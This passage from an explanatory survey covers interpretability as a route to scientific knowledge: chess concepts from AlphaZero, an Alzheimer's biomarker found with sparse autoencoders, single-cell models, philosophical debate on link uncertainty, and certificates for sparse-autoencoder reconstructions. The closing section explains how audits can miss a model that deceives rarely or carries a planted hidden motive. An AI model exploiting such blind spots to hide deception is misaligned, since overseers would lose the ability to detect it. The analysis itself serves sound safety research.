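Together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles correctly to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error for results like these is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than their figure implies, but still unlikely to be pure chance.

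It is also unclear what caused the gain. The new puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, not any particular concept. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely because grandmasters already search for unobvious ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help determine the cause. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

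In one puzzle that illustrates a concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster called a move in another puzzle for the same concept useful but "not natural".

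In DEKI's terms, AlphaZero's internal positions and plans denote positions and plans in chess. Each prototype has the concept and draws attention to it, as a sample on a paint card does with its color. The key is the set of inequalities, which links a direction in the network to particular positions and moves. The imputed claim is that plans of this kind are good in positions of this kind.

The grandmasters' scores provide little evidence about that last claim, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero had misjudged a type of position, a grandmaster who learned the mistake would have scored higher. AlphaZero is strong enough that such mistakes are unlikely in most puzzles. Playing out both the grandmasters' moves and AlphaZero's with an independent chess engine could test the claim directly.

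Concepts that already have names may not fit the whole network, although starting from them would be simpler. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, on a different chess network. Probe accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but mostly fell to 50–65% by layer 15, with chance at 50%. The researchers conclude that later layers "drift toward alien representations". The probes show only that these concepts become harder to detect, which could also happen if the later layers keep just the information needed to choose a move.

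Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Probes for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) dropped from 83.6% on ordinary chess to 72.4% on Chess960. They attribute such drops to memorised patterns. But probes trained and tested only on Chess960 scored almost the same, 72.5%, so the new positions may be harder to classify, or 40 examples per concept may be too few.

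### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA sequences, including these fragments. Its tokens stand for single letters of DNA or for methyl groups, chemical marks that affect how active a gene is. Prima Mente added a classifier that combines Pleiades' activations for many fragments from one person to predict whether that person has Alzheimer's disease.

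Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how the company tried to find out what these predictions depend on. Goodfire develops tools for interpreting networks, and Prima Mente built the model, so both have an interest in a good result.

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

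Length could plausibly matter because of how cells package DNA. DNA winds around spools of protein, and a fragment of about 167 letters corresponds to one spool and the stretch of DNA that links it to the next. Pleiades' representation of length also changes shape near this value. Shorter pieces could come from cells whose DNA packaging is disturbed.

To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire computed seven statistics about fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate measurements per person. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Goodfire resampled this group 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, then produced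 a score for each person.

Goodfire evaluated the scores on 25 people from a separate study, called OPTIMA, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person:

AUROC = (pairs in which the patient scores higher) / (number of patients × number of healthy people).

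Suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three healthy people score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient with 0.9 scores higher than all three healthy people, and the other two patients each score higher than two of them. The patient therefore has the higher score in 7 of the 9 patient-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a doctor can't use it to choose a cutoff or work out how many people a test would misdiagnose.

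The fragment-length classifier also scored 0.78 on the OPTIMA group. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
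| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because 25 people form at most 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, and each person appears in about 12 of them, so a few unusual people can shift the result a lot. The data are compatible with both a test barely better than guessing and a nearly perfect one. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap considerably, so the rise from 0.78 to 0.84 is weak evidence by itself that length predicts better.

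Even a precise score would not establish why fragment length predicts the diagnosis. Goodfire warns that length may track the disease or may correlate with a confounder, such as a difference in how the samples were collected. For example, if staff had stored patients' blood longer than other people's, and storage changed the fragments, a classifier could succeed by detecting storage time. In Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's terms, such a confounder would defeat the inference from fragment length to disease.

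Two parts of the study make some confounders less likely. Goodfire ranked each measurement across regions within the same person, which removes any effect that shifts all regions equally. The OPTIMA group also differed from the Oxford group in age, method of diagnosis, and possibly sample handling. A confounder found only in the Oxford study therefore wouldn't have helped with the OPTIMA group, though one common to both studies could have.

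Goodfire also tried the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (0.41–0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically, not brain disease in general. But the classifier could also score this way if it relied on a confounder that the Parkinson's data lack. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way.

The key here has two parts. The first translates the nine features into fragment length, and it is well supported because anyone can measure a fragment and compare. The second translates a pattern of lengths into Alzheimer's disease. It depends on the small OPTIMA group, and it is the part that a confounder would undermine.

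### What models of single cells have learned

Goodfire used a network to find a new hypothesis. A safer test is whether a method rediscovers what biologists already know. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on an image network's activations and ranked the features by how well they separated two butterfly subspecies. They scored each feature as 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The high-ranking features included the wing traits that experts use to tell the subspecies apart, although the method received only the subspecies names. Beattie and colleagues leave the discovery of unknown traits to future work.

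In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared features with existing knowledge on a much larger scale. The study covers two networks, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million single cells. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ordered by activity. Sparse autoencoders on all of Geneformer's layers produced 82,525 features, and those on scGPT produced 24,527.

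To find out what a feature stands for, Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that activate it most strongly with five databases of genes that work together or control one another. Suppose a database lists 200 of 20,000 genes as involved in cell division. A random set of 20 genes would contain 0.2 of them on average, and the chance of it containing five or more is about one in a million. A feature with five of them among its top 20 therefore gets the annotation "cell division". The study corrected for the very large number of comparisons.

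By this method, 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's had at least one annotation. Depending on the layer, 41% to 55% of Geneformer's features had none. The annotated ones averaged nearly eight annotations each, so a match doesn't identify a single meaning.

Some annotations also described what a feature does inside the network. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time and measured how the predictions changed. For the median feature, the change was 2.36 times as large for the genes in its annotation as for other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no difference. That result is hard to interpret because the real activity levels were missing and every gene was given the same made-up value.

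The features without annotations could be noise or could correspond to biology that nobody has catalogued. At least 95% of them tended to be active together with annotated features. This is weak evidence for meaning, as Kendiukhov points out, because each layer's features form only 6 to 12 large groups that include almost everything. In DEKI's terms, these features have no key, so researchers can see that they exemplify something but cannot turn it into a claim about cells.

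### Testing for cause and effect

Two genes can be active together without influencing each other, because a third gene may control both. If Geneformer had learned which *transcription factors* (proteins that switch genes on or off) control which genes, it could help predict the effects of a drug or a mutation, while a list of genes that tend to be active together would be much less useful.

Kendiukhov tested this with data from an experiment in which biologists had used a technique called CRISPRi to suppress one chosen gene at a time in human cells. The test had three steps:

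- Run Geneformer on 20 cells in which a given gene was suppressed, and find the features whose activations differ clearly from those in untreated cells.
- List the genes that activate these features most strongly.
- If the suppressed gene codes for a transcription factor, check whether the list contains more of the factor's known targets than chance would predict.

Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, so Geneformer's activations do indicate that something has happened to the cell. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%) passed the last step, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the standard for success.

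The autoencoder might have caused the poor result, because its training data came from a single type of cell. Kendiukhov therefore trained another one on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. This time 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the original three did. Such a complete change suggests that the factors passed by chance. If each test had a 5% false positive rate, two or three of the 48 factors would pass even if the features contained no information about regulation.

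Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself, because it has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others. The results and Kendiukhov's earlier study of how Geneformer's positions exchange information fit this conclusion but don't prove it. The database of known targets is incomplete, and a factor may control different genes in different tissues. On average only two or three features responded to each suppressed gene, which leaves few genes to compare with the list of targets. Information about regulation could also be spread over many features that each change too little to count.

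A ceiling like the one Garg uses for probes would make the result easier to judge. Researchers could set it by applying the same test to the measured gene activity in the suppressed cells. If the known targets hardly changed there, no feature could be expected to show a change. The failure would be much stronger evidence against Geneformer if the targets changed clearly. The test did not include scGPT, so the negative result applies only to Geneformer.

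### Keys and outside checks compared

| Case | Key | Outside check | What decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions and moves that satisfy a concept's inequalities | Grandmasters' answers to new puzzles | AlphaZero's own moves |
| Alzheimer's | Correlation of features with measured fragment length | Predictions for 25 people from another study | Doctors' diagnoses |
| Single cells | Databases of gene functions | Cells with one gene suppressed | A database of known targets |

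The checks differ in how much they depend on the model. AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the answers, so the grandmasters' gains show mainly that its ideas can be taught. The Alzheimer's diagnoses don't depend on Pleiades, so the OPTIMA group is a better test of a claim about the world, even though it is small. The cell experiment is the only one of the three in which the hoped-for claim failed. It is also the only one in which scientists changed the target itself, and a confounder like storage time can't easily produce the same effect as suppressing a gene.

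The keys differ in how far people can use them without the network. Even if Goodfire's nine features turned out to be products of one particular training run, as features often are, the score of 0.78 would still hold, because Goodfire computed it from fragment lengths and used the features only to decide where to look. The databases of gene functions also exist independently of Geneformer, but this means they can only link a feature to biology that is already known.

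The chess concepts have no such independent description. Schut and colleagues explain them in words but warn that these explanations may not capture the whole idea, and it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. If a concept's direction were an artifact of the method, its puzzles might share no idea, and the grandmasters' gains would need another explanation, such as practice in looking for unnatural moves.

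## When a learned model can be trusted

In 2017 Esteva and colleagues trained a network to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and reported that it did better than dermatologists. A doctor might trust this network in four ways. The doctor might trust it to classify new photographs like those in the test, or photographs of patients who differ from those in the test. The doctor might also believe a claim about how the network works, such as that it relies on pigment, or a claim about the world, such as that this kind of pigment is a sign of cancer.

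For familiar inputs, we can judge how far to trust a network from its score on test examples, without knowing how it works. The examples must come from the same source as the future cases, and nobody can have used them to build the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, N independent test cases let us be 95% confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln 20 / (2N)). For 1,000 photographs that is 3.9 percentage points, so if a network gets 10% of them wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 13.9%.

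The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) points out that the melanoma network learned mostly from white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. To trust it for patients with other skin tones, doctors need test cases from those patients or a good reason to think that the patterns it uses also hold for them. In the earlier three-bit example, a rule failed when one such pattern reversed. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) advises against trusting a model outside the range of its data unless its learning algorithm has built-in assumptions that suit the problem.

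To show that the network relies on pigment, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the pigment in a picture and checking whether the network's answer changes. This test shows how the network behaves, but biopsies are needed to determine whether such pigment is a sign of cancer.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is a bigger obstacle to learning from networks than their opacity. People often blame opacity for how little we learn from networks, since nobody can follow millions of weights.

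A model can be completely transparent and still not show how the world works. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, which showed how segregation could arise from preferences this mild. It didn't show that any real city became segregated that way, and it took two decades for studies to provide some limited evidence that such preferences play a part.

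Not knowing every detail of how a model computes its results is often harmless. A climate scientist whose program computes 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, for example, doesn't need to know the order in which it multiplies the numbers, because the result is the same in any order.

Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The melanoma network has a strong link because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.

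The case for trusting Deep Patient is weaker. It learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicted 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. But it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that the frequency of diabetes tests wasn't informative because doctors routinely order these tests at check-ups. If so, the network's other predictions may partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests.

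Wang and Kosinski trained a network on photographs from dating websites to predict sexual orientation. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it picked out the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. The result is weak evidence for that theory because, as they acknowledged, the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which hormones before birth don't determine.

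The comparison gives good reason to think that opacity isn't the main difference between these networks. But opacity still matters when people try to strengthen a link, because they have to find out whether a network relies on a face or a haircut. Sullivan accepts that we could learn very little from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs, but she thinks researchers usually know more, partly from methods that highlight the regions of a picture that mattered most. Such methods have shown that one network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

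### Networks as toy models

Sullivan's later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares networks with highly idealised toy models such as Schelling's. An idealisation is a way in which a model differs from its target. Schelling's model leaves out the cost of moving and every reason to move except the neighbours. Networks differ from their targets too. The melanoma network receives images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and a trained network may rely on proxies for the real causes.

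Some philosophers object that a network can't represent a target it resembles so little. Sullivan, following Nguyen, replies that a model doesn't have to resemble its target if its users have a key, a rule for translating features of the model into claims about the target. For example, a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama supports the same conclusions about his appearance as an ordinary one, if viewers know to invert the colours.

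This reply works better for inverted colours than for shrunken pictures. Inversion is reversible, but shrinking loses detail, so a key for shrunken pictures can support only conclusions that don't depend on that detail. Only a test can show whether a diagnosis of melanoma is one of them.

Interpreting the melanoma network takes two translations. An interpretability method first translates its weights into something people understand, such as differences in pigment. A second translation rule then turns the network's definite classification into a weaker claim, that moles with such differences are more likely to be melanomas. The first translation can go wrong as well as the second, because the interpretability method is itself an idealised model.

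Sullivan proposes that opaque models fail to provide understanding when one of their idealisations fails, not merely because they differ from their targets. On her account, researchers can look for problems in a model's idealisations, but she leaves open how to recognise one that has failed.

### An unknown link or an unknown mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates the role of networks in explanations. Schelling made up a rule and left the comparison with cities for later, whereas training fits a network to data from the start. Jensen therefore compares networks with *phenomenological models*, which describe regularities without giving the mechanism behind them. Kepler's ellipses were a model of this kind until Newton explained them. On this view, the dependencies that a network finds have empirical support, but we don't know what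 causes them, which Jensen calls *mechanism uncertainty*.

Suppose that 40 of 50 patients who have frequent scans develop a disease, compared with 10 of 50 patients who don't. A network could learn to predict the disease from the number of scans. This pattern could arise because doctors scanned people who already seemed ill, or because radiation from the scans caused the disease. If a hospital then gave all 100 patients frequent scans, there would be 50 cases under the first explanation and 80 under the second.

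*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) argues that in the kind of data on which machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms normally produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data. Neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is therefore enough to establish a mechanism.

Jensen's diagnosis fits the scans well but is less apt when the data represent something other than what people want to know. In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) call this a representational failure and distinguish it from a failure of the empirical link, where nothing shows that the model is connected to its target.

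*Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (Sullivan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a network that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It classed patients with asthma as low-risk. The data supported this, but only because hospitals already had treatment plans for these patients. The network had learned the risk under existing treatment, while doctors deciding whom to treat needed to know the risk without it. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because those patients would have received the same treatment. A weak empirical link, by contrast, may improve with clinical trials or further studies of the same question.

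Shech and Tamir also suggest that networks help us understand the relationships among the features represented in the data. They think it inappropriate to expect a network to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan answers that scientists study those relationships to learn about something else, and that a network can suggest explanations, which then need support from outside evidence. Part of this dispute is about what to call understanding, but nobody in it holds that a trained network can establish a cause by itself.

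### What the parts stand for

Even if a whole network represents its target, its parts may not represent parts of the target. In a simple formula they do. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example with data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

The model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and the prediction rises by 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese.

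Physicists have simulated flowing liquids with points that hop around a grid in fixed time steps. The simulation reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but water isn't structured like the grid. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that we should treat networks like the grid. Their inputs and outputs represent parts of the system being modeled because people have assigned them that meaning, but the evidence doesn't justify a general belief that the units, layers and weights in between represent anything in particular.

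Duede illustrates how people come to think otherwise with a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a chemical compound. Its first layer grouped elements roughly as the periodic table does, and its developers concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. In Duede's terms, they had moved from a model-directed reading, about how the network processes its inputs, to a world-directed one, about chemistry itself.

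Duede goes through the usual reasons for making this move and finds each of them too weak:

- Image networks have layers, as the visual cortex does. But the cortex sends roughly ten times as much information backwards as forwards, and image networks have nothing comparable.
- A heat map may highlight an eagle's beak. The network may still depend on units that stay inactive, or in other pictures on the blurred backgrounds typical of wildlife photographs.
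- Each layer computes its values from those of the layer before, which makes it tempting to think that the network builds complex concepts out of simple ones. But a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, even if it preserves most of the information about the orchard.
- If every unit contributes to everything the network represents, there is no reason to expect any single unit to have a meaning of its own.

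These arguments show only that the usual reasons for thinking a network's parts represent something are not enough, so some parts may still do so. The successful edits to Othello-GPT's board directions are compatible with Duede's view, because Duede considers units and weights, not directions, and rejects only the general belief that the parts represent something. Still, the edits show that a claim about one part of one network can be well supported. Researchers have to make the case for each part separately, which is much harder for moles or DNA than for a game in which they can look up every fact.

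### From the whole model to a quantity in the world

Freiesleben and colleagues share Duede's doubts about single units, one of which responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They propose a five-step method for studying the model as a whole instead of its parts. Their example is a researcher who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills.

The researcher first states the question as a real-world quantity, in this case the average maths grade Y among students with a given Portuguese grade p.

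Next, the researcher checks whether a perfect model would determine this quantity. A network that minimises squared error approximates m(X), the average maths grade of students who share all the recorded attributes X, such as age, parents' education and Portuguese grade. Averaging m(X) over the students with Portuguese grade p gives exactly the quantity in question:

E[Y | P = p] = E[m(X) | P = p].

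The third step is to apply the same averaging rule to the trained network instead of the perfect model. The rule must be continuous, so that a nearly perfect network gives a nearly correct answer. The fourth step is to estimate the average from a finite number of students. For example, if three students have a 12 in Portuguese and the network predicts maths grades of 9, 11 and 13 for them, the estimate is 11.

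The last step is to report the uncertainty, which arises because the trained network differs from the perfect one and because the researcher has data on only some students. Retraining the network and repeating the calculation on resampled data shows how much the answer varies. In the example, the answer was stable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. An interval that covers both sources of uncertainty is valid only if the training procedure finds the perfect model on average, and nobody can test that assumption.

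Using a network is more useful than averaging the students' real maths grades when the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or still in the future. The network then estimates the missing outcomes by interpolating between known cases.

The averages must also be taken over realistic students. Many interpretability methods shuffle one input independently of the others, which creates combinations that never occur. This can be useful to an auditor, who may want to know how the network handles impossible inputs, but the results can't be relied on for real students. The answer also describes only an association. Whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades is a causal question, and answering it requires an experiment or further assumptions.

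The uncertainty researchers report has to fit the claim they make, as *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues for scientific machine learning in general. A network's 90% confidence that one student will pass doesn't measure how certain the relationship between the two subjects is.

The procedure works best when the inputs are already meaningful. Questions about moles involve concepts such as "uneven pigment", which someone must first translate into pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such translations notoriously hard to find. Researchers who hope to find them with extracted features must then check whether those features are the right ones.

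### Where theory comes in

Freiesleben's researcher needed some knowledge of schools. To have enough students at each grade, they copied the data and shifted the Portuguese grades in the copies by up to three points, reasoning that performance varies from day to day and teachers grade inconsistently.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this background theory goes into a network. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that building a network is mostly independent of the theory of the field that uses it, and that the model is theory-laden only in a weak sense, which they call "theory-infection". Their opponents hold that theory is as essential in machine learning as in the rest of science. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, argue that data themselves can yield theoretically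 grounded models.

Gradient descent is the same procedure whether the pictures show skin moles or birds, so methods move easily between sciences. Preparing the data, however, requires choices specific to each field. Deep Patient converted patient records into clinically relevant categories and left out HIV because it depends so much on behaviour. Taxonomists supplied the labels for BioCLIP 2. If a network trained on such labels groups birds as taxonomists do, the agreement is weak evidence for the taxonomy.

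Interpreting a network takes even more theory than building one. The link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease was plausible because biologists know how cells package DNA. Theory can also mislead. Wang and Kosinski explained their result with a theory about hormones, but haircuts and camera angles could explain it too. Theory helps most when it predicts something that a rival explanation doesn't, so that a new observation can decide between them.

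### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Safety audits may depend on claims about a model's internals, such as that no feature related to deception was active. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder reads a reconstruction of the model's activations, and the reconstruction may omit something the model relies on. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate to show that the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour.

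They replace the activations at one layer of a language model with the SAE's reconstruction, built from the 64 strongest entries, and run the remaining layers as usual. This gives them a proxy for the original model. The proxy may use only entries from a pool, which they collect beforehand by running the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of separate text. If R is the average loss in predicting the next token, measured in bits, then

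R(model) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη.

Here ε is the average difference in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is how often new text needs an entry outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The researchers can calculate Δ exactly, but they must estimate R(proxy), ε and η from a sample. They use Hoeffding's inequality to correct for sampling error, which gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

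At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test sequences, the proxy's loss was 6.2 bits. The other two terms added about 1 bit and the correction added 0.7, for a bound of 7.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if the bound is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability, which is 16.97 bits for this model. The table shows the lowest bound possible with unlimited test data, and how often the original and reconstructed versions had the same most likely next token.

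| Layer | Lowest possible bound (bits) | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Layers 4 and 16 can't pass however much text the researchers test, but layer 20 can, even though the reconstruction changes the model's most likely token nearly two thirds of the time. Passing is therefore a low bar, and auditors will learn more from ε and the rate of agreement than from whether a layer passes. A direct test without the SAE bounds the model's loss more tightly, at 5.5 bits, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. They accept the certificate's looser bound because a direct test provides no information about the SAE.

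The guarantee holds only if the model and the SAE stay unchanged and the researchers fix the pool before the test. The test sequences must also be independent samples of the kind of text the guarantee covers, which here is 32-token pieces of English web text. The certificates were still informative when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random and measured everything again, but not when all the tokens were random. An auditor would need a new certificate for long conversations and another for computer code.

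An average can also hide the cases an audit is meant to find. Suppose a model deceives its user in one sequence out of 10,000, and the reconstruction is as wrong as possible on that sequence. This adds 17/10,000 = 0.0017 bits to ε, far too little to notice next to the 0.9 bits at layer 30.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say they do not address whether the dictionary entries mean what people think they mean, or what the entries cause. In one experiment they kept the activation values but assigned them to the wrong entries, and the reconstruction got much worse. The learned directions therefore matter, but they note that the same could happen with a dictionary of meaningless directions.

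An auditor who reports that a model has no hidden motive also needs to know how often the method would have found one. Agents with a natural language autoencoder identified a planted motive in at most 15% of attempts. If one model in ten had a hidden motive, and an audit detected 15% of those motives with no false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden motive only from 10% to 8.6%. An audit that detected 95% of them would lower it to 0.6%.
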